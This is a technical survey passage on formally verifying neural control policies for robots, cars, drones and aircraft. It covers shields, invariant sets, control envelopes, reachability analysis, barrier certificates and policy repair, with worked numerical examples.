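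*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distills neural policies for teams of drones on a simulated grid into decision trees, then verifies the trees. The trees chose the same action as the original networks in 97.9 percent of cases, and the verified collision probability for five drones was 0.3 percent per episode. But an episode lasts 200 steps, and each step has a 2.1 percent chance of a disagreement that could, in the worst case, lead to a collision. The worst-case bound for the original policy is therefore 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For disagreements to add at most one percentage point to the bound, the tree would have to agree with the network in 99.995 percent of cases.

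In 10,000 simulated episodes, the original networks had a collision rate of 0.2 percent, so the worst case is far from typical. Only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred close to another drone. These results are good evidence about the drones in that simulation, but they come from testing, and the proof about the tree adds little to them.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, account for the difference between copy and original explicitly. Their original controllers use camera images to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, or drive a car out of a valley. The copies are small networks that work with physical quantities such as angle and speed, and each copy only has to imitate the original in one part of the state space. For every small group of starting states, the method has three steps:

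1. Compute an over-approximation of all the states that the copy can lead to.
2. Run the copy and the original from 60 random starts and measure how far apart they drift in each run.
3. Widen the computed set by the third-largest of these 60 distances.

The original has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within the widened set from a new random start in the same group. Of the starting states that were safe in simulation, the method verified 79 percent for the pendulum, 72 percent for the car and 75 percent for the cart. At least 97.9 percent of the states it declared safe were safe in simulation. Widening the set of actions instead of the set of states was more cautious and verified only 41, 27 and 72 percent, respectively. Sensor noise also reduced coverage, to 53 percent for the pendulum at the higher of two noise levels.

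These results cover whole runs, whereas FEARL's properties concern single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) classifies checks on single decisions as step-wise verification, which evaluates the policy independently of its environment. But FEARL has no copying error, because engineers verify the same module that picks the action.

The copying error also disappears if the small model replaces the large one. In *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a decision tree from the start. A verifier follows every state the tree can lead to, step by step. If it finds a possible violation, it traces the violation back to earlier states, and training resumes from there. In 53 of 60 runs on the car in the valley, this produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. For the pole on the cart,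 the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. This check is needed even when training scores are high, since one tree with a nearly perfect score was provably safe for only 27 steps.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) takes a similar approach with neural networks, searching for policies with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units and verifying them statistically.

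A tree like König's could in principle serve as FEARL's safety module. But it would have to take the context vector as additional inputs, and König and colleagues tested their method on two tasks with only two and four state variables. The verifier would also need a model of how the context changes from one step to the next, which means predicting what the camera will see and how the large controller will respond.

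## What must hold for the region map and the shield to be safe together

Proving properties of single decisions, as FEARL does, only rules out immediate harm. A robot that relies on such proofs can still crash, even if the verifier and the shield both work perfectly.

### Safe for the next step, but not for long

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, chooses its acceleration ten times per second and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The verified property is that the car must not hit the wall during the next step. A state 8 m from the wall passes this check, because the car covers only about 1 m in the next 0.1 seconds. But the car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, so even if it brakes immediately, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

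Turning on the shield later doesn't help. Suppose the car starts 12.5 m from the wall, where it can still stop, and the policy keeps its speed constant. A map built on the one-step property keeps the shield off at each 1 m step from 11.5 m down to 1.5 m. The shield turns on only at 0.5 m, where the next step would hit the wall. It brakes as hard as it can, but the car still crashes at 9.7 m/s.

### The condition for a sound combination

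Let W be the set of states from which the shield can keep the system safe forever. Every state in W is safe, and from each one the shield can find an action that leads back into W without passing through an unsafe state. The action must work under every allowed disturbance, such as any gust of wind up to a stated strength.

For the car, W contains the states where the distance d is at least the stopping distance v²/10. A step of full braking reduces both distances by the same amount, so a car that starts the step in W also ends it in W.

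The map and the shield together keep the system safe for ever if three things hold:

1. The system starts in W.
2. In every certified state in W, the policy's own action leads safely back into W under every allowed disturbance.
3. In every uncertified state in W, the shield lets an action through only if it leads safely back into W, and otherwise substitutes one that does.

The proof is by induction. The system is in W at the start. Suppose it is in W at some step. If the state is certified, the policy's action leads to a state in W. If it isn't, so does the action that the shield allows or substitutes. The system is therefore in W at the next step, and so at every step. It never reaches an unsafe state, because W contains none and the system passes through none between steps.

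This makes W an invariant set, meaning that the closed loop (the policy, shield and environment interacting over many steps) never leaves W once inside. The certified region doesn't have to be invariant. The system may leave it at any time, as long as it stays in W, where the shield can take over. The verifier can also ignore every state outside W, because the system never gets there.

A car that holds its speed of 10 m/s must still have 10 m left after the step, so the certified region now begins at 11 m. If the car starts at 12.5 m, the shield turns on at 10.5 m and the car stops with half a metre to spare.

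Researchers in runtime assurance have long used this kind of induction. In Mehmood and colleagues' design, the decision module always holds a sequence of commands that would keep the system safe indefinitely from its current state, so the system stays safe whatever the advanced controller proposes. Combining a shield with verification adds the requirement on certified states, because nothing checks the action there at run time.

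Some states need no network verification. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, bases its switching on all the states that any controller could reach within a given time. If the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², every action at 10 m/s from a distance of 11.4 m or more leads back into W, so the shield can stay off there for any policy, even after retraining. At that speed, verifying the network can only add states between 10 and 11.4 m to the region where the shield can stay off. With longer steps or a stronger engine, it could add more.

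### When a one-step property is enough

The agent in Particle World has no momentum. It moves in one direction by 0.055 times the network's highest output and can stand still at the next step, so every collision-free position belongs to W. Returning to W is therefore the same as not colliding in this step, which is the property Corsi and colleagues verify.

The region map and the shield are safe together only if obstacles don't move and the sensors report the free distance for the agent's whole body. If an obstacle could approach, standing still would not always be safe.

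If the network's outputs never exceed 1, no step is longer than 0.055, so an agent with more than 0.055 of room on all four sides can't collide. This is true in 0.945⁴, or about 80 percent, of the input volume. For any such network, four comparisons would therefore be enough to keep the shield off in this region. Corsi and colleagues measured activation rates of 29 to 45 percent with their map, and it would be useful to measure the rate with this much simpler test.

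For machines with momentum, safety also depends on whether the policy's inputs describe the whole state. If the car's policy receives the distance but not the speed, an input of 8 m could come from a car that is crawling or from one that can barely stop in time. The map may certify this input only if the policy's action is right for every state in W that could produce it.

The indoor properties in FEARL refer to laser distances but not to speed, so they may not leave a robot enough room to brake. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop. Their 20 cm threshold would leave enough room if the robot decides at least every 0.15 seconds, but not if it decides once per second.

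### Gaps in the published pipeline

Several details of the pipeline by Corsi and colleagues could break the guarantee even where one-step properties are enough. All of them are fairly simple to fix.

**Timeouts.** The pseudocode moves a box from the safe list to the shielded list only if Marabou returns SAT. A query that times out or runs out of memory doesn't return SAT, so its box would stay on the safe list without a proof. Timeouts probably didn't affect the Particle World results, because verifying each policy took 1.4 to 2.3 hours in total, less than the three-hour limit for a single query. Certifying a box only if Marabou returns UNSAT, as we did for the toy policy, fixes the problem.

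The shield stays off for inputs that are on neither list, because the robot turns it on only when its input lies in a shielded box. A reading outside the expected range is in no box, so the shield stays off just when something may be wrong. The same happens if a faulty sensor returns "not a number", because comparing that value with a box's bounds always gives false.

It is safer to check whether the input lies in a certified box and turn the shield on if it doesn't. FEARL works this way, since Corsi and colleagues define its uncertified region as everything outside the certified one. This also keeps the shield on in undecided boxes. Engineers who prefer to store the shielded boxes can add a range check before the lookup.

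Such inputs do occur. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tested a shield that checked actions only in states covered by its model. The highway simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the modelled range, which would have turned the shield off, so they had to change the speed limits in that check.

**Margins.** Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05, the network scores "right" at 0.50 and "up" at 0.48, and there is 0.02 of free space on the right. The agent moves right by 0.50 × 0.055 = 0.0275 and collides. The verifier doesn't report this collision, because "right" won by only 0.02. A sound margin would also count a violation when the wrong action narrowly loses.

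The shield and the verifier must cover the same properties. The shield enforced 1,000 formulas in each environment, while the verifier checked four properties in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation. If a formula forbids something that the verified properties allow, nothing enforces that formula in the certified region. If the shield lacks one of the verified properties, that property can fail in the uncertified region. Deriving the shield and the verifier's query from the same formula solves both problems.

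**Some requirements depend on past actions.** Suppose a robot must never turn left twice in a row. It turns left in a certified box, where the shield is off, then enters an uncertified box. If the shield has no record of the turn, it may allow another. The shield therefore has to record every action, including those it doesn't check, and this record has to be part of the state that the map uses. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to prove, for some requirements of this kind, that the shield will always have a safe action available.

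**Random actions.** FEARL's safety module outputs a probability for each action, and the property to prove can be that the most probable action is not forbidden. A proof of this property doesn't cover a robot that draws its actions at random from these probabilities, because the robot will sometimes pick a less probable action, which may be forbidden. The robot therefore has to execute the most probable action whenever the shield is off.

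**Sampled regions.** If the map comes from sampling alone, the policy may leave W from a small part of the certified region. FEARL's bound limits how often unsafe steps occur, but a single step out of W can make a crash unavoidable. If 0.1 percent of steps are unsafe, a 500-step episode can have up to a 50 percent chance of containing at least one. Verifying the sampled boxes, as Corsi and colleagues did in Particle World, fixes this.

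### Proving a network against a control envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method that meets the condition on certified states directly. It uses a control envelope, a rule that determines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. For the car, the envelope could always allow full braking, and allow holding the speed only if d − 0.1v is at least v²/10. The method has three steps:

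1. Describe the machine's motion with differential equations and prove that a set of states is invariant for every controller that stays within the envelope. The researchers do this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.
2. Convert the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action and is true only if the envelope allows that action.
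3. Use a network verifier to search for a state in the invariant set where the network's action makes the formula false. If the answer is UNSAT, the network keeps the system safe for an unlimited time.

The theorem prover analyses the motion and the verifier analyses the network, so neither has to handle both. The proof about the motion also covers the time between decisions, which can vary up to a maximum T. After retraining the network, engineers only have to repeat the third step.

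Prebet and colleagues illustrate the method with a car without momentum. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep the position p above zero. The envelope allows any v with p + Tv > 0, and the verifier searches for a positive p where the network chooses a v that breaks this rule. A one-step property is enough, as in Particle World.

With momentum, the formulas contain squares such as v², which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and pass the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. This approximation can produce false alarms, but a ReLU network is linear in a small region around each counterexample, so a general-purpose solver can check the exact formula there, and the procedure as a whole is sound and complete.

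The method also avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For one aircraft property, it needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the formula directly could produce up to 39 trillion cases.

### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues first tested the method on cruise control, where a car follows another driving at constant speed. The invariant set is the one from the braking example, with the gap and the relative speed in place of d and v. A network with four layers of 64 ReLU units produced unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes.

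The researchers retrained the network twice, starting about 13 percent of the runs in the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. The final network was provably safe except in about four millionths of the input range, where gaps are very small and relative speeds are low. The proof took 124 seconds. The researchers suggest that an emergency-braking controller cover the remaining region, which would satisfy all three conditions for a sound combination. The best of four tools that follow the motion over time took 711 seconds to prove safety for only 0.1 seconds of motion, starting from 0.009 percent of the states.

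The guarantee covers only the range of inputs the verifier analysed, here gaps of up to 100 units. A complete system would have to turn the shield on whenever the car leaves this range.

The largest test used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has 270 ReLU units, and the previous advisory determines which one is used. The table shows the results for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

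| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 |
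| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two positive results don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and both networks have counterexamples when the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

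The method also exposed a flaw in a network that steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The network completed 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing had missed them because they are dangerous only under particular sequences of gusts, which hardly ever occur when the simulator draws gusts at random. Teuber and colleagues also counted a region as potentially unsafe if the solver couldn't settle it within four seconds.

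### When the network fails the proof

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car that follows another on a highway. The allowed disturbances include sudden braking by the car ahead and variations in the follower's own braking power. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², and the follower can count on only 5 m/s². The car ahead can stop in 45 m, but the follower may need 90 m. A reaction time of up to one second can add another 30 m. To hold its speed safely, the follower must stay more than 75 m plus a car's length behind.

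Their first network failed verification, with 14,917 counterexample regions. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard, the network crashed 996 times. With a shield derived from the same formula as the verifier's query, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Every run started in the invariant set, as the theorem requires.

A second network, trained in traffic where other cars often braked hard, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked.

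Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes using such counterexample regions together with a runtime monitor to keep the system from executing unsafe actions. Checking the highway formula at every step would probably be faster than looking up on a map whether the system is in one of these regions and needs the monitor, because the formula takes only a few multiplications. Engineers could still use verification to find where the policy needs retraining. If verification succeeds everywhere, the machine can run without a shield, which matters most when there is no obvious safe action to fall back on.

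## Computing regions that stay safe over time

Teuber and colleagues could start from a known invariant set because one formula describes the physics of braking. For most machines nobody has such a formula, so a program has to find the set by searching for states from which the closed loop stays safe under the given policy. Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes the smallest safety margin the system will reach from each state. A barrier certificate defines a region, and a proof that no single step leaves the region shows that the system stays inside it.

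### Following a set of states forward

Take an invented drone that tries to hover at a fixed point. Its state consists of its position p relative to that point and its speed v, and it chooses an acceleration u once per second. To keep the numbers round, let the next position be p + v and the next speed v + u. The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

u = ReLU(−0.5p − v) − ReLU(0.5p + v)

This always equals −0.5p − v, so one step of the closed loop takes the drone from (p, v) to (p + v, −0.5p).

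Suppose p and v both start between −1 and 1. After one step, p lies between −2 and 2 and v between −0.5 and 0.5, but p = 2 occurs only with v = −0.5. The reachable states form a slanted parallelogram that fills half of its bounding box. A program that stores only the box also allows p = 2 with v = 0.5, so it calculates that p could reach 2.5 in the second step, when the drone can get no further than 1.5. If there is a wall at 2.2, the program reports a possible collision even though the drone is safe.

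A cruder method loses even more precision by passing only the range of the network's outputs to the model of the motion. On the starting box, the output lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the method allows a drone with v = 1 to speed up by another 1.5, although the policy always brakes when v = 1.

| Steps | True range of p | Boxing after every step | Boxing, and passing on only the range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
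| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±2 | ±2 | ±2 |
| 2 | ±1.5 | ±2.5 | ±4.5 |
| 10 | ±0.09 | ±31 | ±4,336 |

The true set shrinks because the policy works, but the boxes in the third column grow by about 37 percent per step. Halving the starting boxes' width only delays the problem by about two steps. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how this growth, known as the wrapping effect, made errors compound quickly in tools that analysed the network and the dynamics separately.

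Later methods keep more of the connection between state and action. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy and the dynamics as one function and propagates linear bounds through both, which avoids the losses in the last column. For machines that move continuously between decisions, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network and following the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. This also covers the states between decisions, where a collision could otherwise go unnoticed.

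Another remedy is to stop enclosing the reachable states in a box after every step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which starts each step from the previous enclosure, from symbolic analysis, which puts several steps into one optimisation problem. For the drone, a symbolic analysis of two steps gives the correct ±1.5. But every step adds another copy of the network to the problem, so for a network with 64 ReLU units, ten steps put 640 units into a single query.

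Following the set for ten steps proves safety for only those ten steps, unless the set returns to a region it has already covered. After four steps, the drone's true set is the starting box shrunk to a quarter of its width. Later steps therefore repeat the first four on a smaller scale, and the drone never moves further than 2 from its target. The sets from the first four steps together form an invariant set. The boxes in the table keep growing and never return, so the same analysis with boxes proves nothing about long-run safety.

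One can also work backward from a target and compute the states that can reach it safely. This backward set must be an under-approximation, whereas a forward set must be an over-approximation. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use backward sets to train a controller for a simulated car. The sets guarantee that a safe action exists, but not that the network outputs it, so the guarantee for the network is statistical. Xu and colleagues judge that reachability analysis of neural controllers still scales poorly to many dimensions and long time horizons.

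### The worst moment ahead

Let h(x) measure how badly state x violates the safety constraint, where h(x) ≤ 0 means that x satisfies it. The value function V(x) is the largest value h ever reaches if the machine starts in x and follows its policy. If V(x) ≤ 0, a machine that starts in x and follows this policy stays safe forever.

For the car from the previous section, h is −d and, if the car brakes as hard as it can, V is v²/10 − d. At a distance of 8 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h is −8, well below zero, but V is 2 because the car needs 10 m to stop.

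In discrete time, the value function satisfies

V(x) = max(h(x), V(next x)),

since the worst moment is either now or later. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis takes its name from the continuous-time version of this equation. If the equation also picks the best action at every state, its solution describes the largest region that any shield could protect.

The classical method stores V at the points of a grid, starts with V = h, and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10⁴ points, a four-dimensional one has 10⁸ and a six-dimensional one has 10¹². At four bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes up 4 terabytes. A drone that moves and turns freely in space has 12 state variables, so its grid would need 10²⁴ points.

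A neural network can learn V from randomly sampled states without a grid, but its errors can make the region invalid. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a robot dog violated the constraint after starting from a state that a value network from earlier work had classified as safe.

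Yang and colleagues therefore prove two properties of the trained network. Every state with V(x) ≤ 0 must satisfy the constraint, and its successor must also have V ≤ 0. Any function with these two properties defines a safe invariant set, even if it approximates the true value function poorly. The quality of the approximation affects only the size of the set.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate drops the connection to the value function altogether. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B that meets three conditions, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

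1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. B(next x) ≤ λB(x) for every state that isn't unsafe.

The system starts in a state where B ≤ 0. By the second condition, a state x with B(x) ≤ 0 isn't unsafe, so the third condition applies and gives B(next x) ≤ λB(x) ≤ 0. B therefore never becomes positive, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the hovering drone, one certificate is

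B = (p + v)² + v² − 5.

On the starting box, B is at most 0, with equality at p = v = 1. The sum of squares halves at every step, because substituting the next state gives (0.5p + v)² + 0.25p², which is half of (p + v)² + v². The third condition therefore holds with λ = 1. If the wall is at 3.2, every state beyond it has B > 0. Together, these facts prove safety for unlimited time without tracking a set of states from step to step.

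With the wall at 2.2, the drone is still safe, but this certificate fails because it includes states such as (p = 2.5, v = −1.25), which the drone never reaches from its starting box. Proving the drone safe would require a certificate that fits the reachable states more closely.

Neural networks are useful as certificates because they can represent regions of many shapes. A verifier checks each condition on a single function that combines the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN search over boxes, whereas the certified region usually has a curved edge. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove that every state in a surrounding box is outside the region *or* satisfies the condition. The next state must also lie in the box, because the proof doesn't cover states outside it.

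In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition instead limits how fast the certificate's value can move towards the boundary. The verifier must therefore bound the certificate network's gradient as well as its output. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend linear bounds to these gradients and split the state space wherever the bounds are too loose. They identify the size of the certificate network and the number of state variables as the two main limits on verification.

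### How far neural certificates have scaled

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. They first train a value network to approximate V. They then use a gradient search to find states that break one of the two properties, and train the network on those states. When the search finds no more, an exact solver either proves the properties or returns another counterexample.

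Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified region, because a smaller region is easier to certify. The region vanished on a robot arm with six state variables. To counter this, the training also rewards the network for including states that are safe now and enter the region in one step, since these states also belong in the region. This brought the certified share on the robot arm to 40 percent.

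Proof times depend heavily on how many linear pieces the networks have. Yang and colleagues reduced this number by penalising networks in which neighbouring states activate different ReLU units. For a unicycle model, the proof time fell from 43 minutes to 12 seconds.

The gradient search finds isolated points and can miss whole areas of failure, which the slow exact solver then has to find. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a search for regions. The program uses decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does, to find boxes that appear to contain only violations. It draws training examples from these boxes and checks each example before using it. Sampling only guides the training, and the exact solver still has to prove the final certificate.

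The table shows the time for the final proof and the certified share, which is the percentage of safe states that the certificate includes. Both teams counted a state as safe if a 100-step simulation from it produced no violation. Each certificate has two hidden layers of 32 units.

| Task | State variables | Proof time, Yang | Certified, Yang | Proof time, Clement | Certified, Clement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
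| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 s | 94% | not tested | not tested |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 s | 96% | 2.6 s | 97% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 12 s | 91% | 52 s | 95% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1.4 s | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 2.9 s | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 172 s | 40% | 5.1 s | 45% |
| Point mass | 4 | 48 s | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| Model racing car | 4 | not tested | not tested | 9.0 s | 62% |
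| Robot dog | 5 | 312 s | 87% | not tested | not tested |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 40% | 70 s | 70% |

The two teams used different computers and settings, so comparing the new method with Clement and colleagues' own runs of the old one is fairer. On the robot arm, the certified share rose from 49 to 70 percent, and total training time fell from 133 to 29 minutes. On the racing car, the old method found no certificate within 150 minutes. On the pole on a cart, the certified share did not rise, probably because the safe region has curved edges that boxes fit poorly.

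The number of state variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Yang's robot arm has six, but its linear dynamics made the proof over 30 times faster than the one for the pole on a cart. No system in the table has more than six. Larger certificate networks are also nearly untested here. Clement and colleagues doubled the layer width to 64 units, but only on the pendulum.

These proofs also do not show that large neural policies are safe. In eight of Yang's nine tasks, the policy is a simple linear rule with limits on its output. The ninth task, a robot dog, has a neural policy, but the researchers fitted one network to the dog's motion under that policy and proved the certificate for the fitted network.

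### Turning a certificate into a shield

A simple policy with a certificate can serve as a backup for a more capable one. At every step, Clement and colleagues' shield predicts the next state under the main policy's action. If that state is certified safe (V ≤ 0), the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy's action. In both cases the next state lies in the certified region, so the induction from the previous section applies.

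The argument holds only if the system starts in the region and the verified model of the backup's motion is exact. The team tested the shield on the model racing car, whose certificate accounts for the free space on the left and right. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car crashed every time under the main controller and four times under the backup controller, but never with the shield. With only five runs, the true crash rate with the shield could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

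The verified model assumes that the free corridor has a constant width, but an obstacle narrows it, so the backup's four crashes don't contradict its certificate. To handle this narrowing, the team added a rule that brakes the car when the predicted state falls outside the certified region, but the proof doesn't cover this rule. The shield overrode the main controller in 58 percent of steps. On a real track, the shielded car passed six obstacles without a collision.

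### Repairing the policy when the proof fails

A failed safety proof usually shows where the system becomes unsafe, but not which earlier action caused it. Retraining the whole network may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) developed ReachECO, a program that searches backward for the action that has to change, in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

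ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one fixed action per cell. It uses a kind of network that converts exactly into a digital circuit. Reachability analysis is easier for these controllers because, once the program cuts a box along the cell borders, each piece has a single known action and there is no network to approximate.

The program follows the reachable boxes forward until an action leads into an unsafe state. It then tries other actions at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.

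For the car from the previous section, whose policy holds its speed at 10 m/s, the first failure appears 0.5 m from the wall. Braking from 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m doesn't prevent the crash at that step. Braking from 4.5 m prevents that crash and leaves the car 12 cm from the wall after five steps, but it is still moving at 7.5 m/s and will crash in the next step. The search has to resume and move the start of braking back to 10.5 m.

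ReachECO can avoid much of this work by recording states from which it has proved a crash unavoidable. On one cruise-control task, this reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. Giving it the exact set of such states from the start reduced the time to 3 seconds.

Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. If it finds none, the program backtracks further.

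Kresse and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- Any controller that ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the reachable set stops growing.
- The program always terminates, though it may answer "unknown".
- It finds a repair if its reachability analysis could certify one that uses the actions it searches, provided the constraint solver doesn't run out of time.

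The last guarantee doesn't cover repairs that are safe in reality but that the over-approximation can't certify.

In adaptive cruise control, one of three benchmarks, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Given the exact set of doomed states, it took about 2 seconds and changed roughly 8 percent of the controllers' behaviour. Retraining the same controllers on the failures took 25 seconds and changed 97 percent. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

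The Docking2D benchmark requires following the sets for more than 850 steps. None of the tools in a 2025 competition had certified its full starting region. ReachECO certified three controllers over a larger region in 15 to 65 minutes, changing 5, 0 and 3,309 cells. The largest repair changed less than 0.001% of all cells.

In Car2D, a car must steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the simulated cars almost never visited. These changes may have removed rare real failures, or they may have been needed only because the reachable sets were too large.

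Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a sparse shield built into the controller. It overrides the original policy in a fixed set of cells and needs no safety reasoning at run time. But all three benchmarks have few dimensions, and the method doesn't apply directly to ordinary networks, whose actions vary within a cell.

### Repairing the certificate when the surroundings change

A certificate also becomes invalid when someone puts a new obstacle in the robot's way. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. They look for a new certificate inside the box, using a new local policy if necessary.

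The two certificates must be compatible where the robot crosses the border of the box. Let B be the old certificate and αB′ the new one, where α is a positive scaling factor. When the robot enters the box, the highest value of αB′ on arrival must be at most λ times the lowest value of B just before entry. For example, if B lies between −4 and −1 before entry and λ is 0.5, αB′ must be at most −2 on arrival. When the robot leaves, the same rule applies with the two certificates swapped. A larger α makes the entry condition easier to meet and the exit condition harder.

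These conditions extend the induction across the border, but they are stricter than the induction requires. For safety alone, it would be enough that the certificate that applies after the crossing is never positive when the system arrives.

The repair has three stages, and the program moves to the next only if the current one fails:

1. Keep the policy and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. Its output is linear in these weights, so linear programming can find them. The program checks the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin that covers the states in between.
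2. Adjust the local policy as well, using gradient descent.
3. Retrain both the policy and the certificate inside the box.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control tasks, and the method repaired every certificate. Repairs for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes. Later repairs mostly needed only the first stage and took 11 to 85 seconds on average. On two tasks, boxes at 60 percent of the default size made the first two stages fail, while boxes at 140 percent required local retraining.

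In the three cases where full retraining succeeded, the method was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining everything from scratch, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In the other cases, full retraining did not succeed within the two-hour limit. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 percent lower than that of the original policy. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the robot has to go around the obstacles.

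The team also compared the repair with a shield over 200 runs per setting. The table shows the results for two of the tasks, each with three obstacles. The repair time is spent only once, while the shield time includes all its checks and interventions.

| Task | Method | Total time | Average reward | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Repair | 95.7 s | 54.59 | 100% |
| B1 | Shield | 573.2 s | 51.30 | 97% |
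| B2 | Repair | 115.4 s | 94.70 | 100% |
| B2 | Shield | 158.6 s | 93.05 | 99% |

Assuming the shield takes the same time in every run, the repair takes less total time than the shield after about 33 runs on B1 and about 146 on B2. The shield takes less time for an obstacle that soon disappears, and Lv and colleagues consider shields well suited to such temporary changes. A robot may also need both methods, because the old certificate gives no protection near a new obstacle until the repair finishes.

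## Building a shield that always has a safe action

A shield can replace an unsafe action only if a safe one exists, and the car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s has none. The designer must therefore find in advance the set W of states from which the shield can keep the system safe forever. Unlike the certificates in the previous section, W depends only on the available actions and not on the policy.

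### Shield synthesis as a game

The standard method treats the problem as a game. The controller picks an action, and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The controller wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. A program finds the winning states as follows:

1. Start with all states that aren't unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each action could lead out of the remaining set.
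3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In this example, a car is one to six cells from a wall and moves at 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it keeps its speed or reduces it by one, then moves forward by the new speed. The road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one cell further. The table shows what happens to each of the 24 states.

| Speed | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Distance 6 |
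|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 2 | out in round 2 | stays |

At distance 4 and speed 3, the car can avoid a crash in the next step by braking. But braking leaves it with speed 2 at distance 2 or 1, and round 1 removed both states. Round 3 removes nothing, so the remaining 17 states form W. Without the slippery road, the program would remove only four states.

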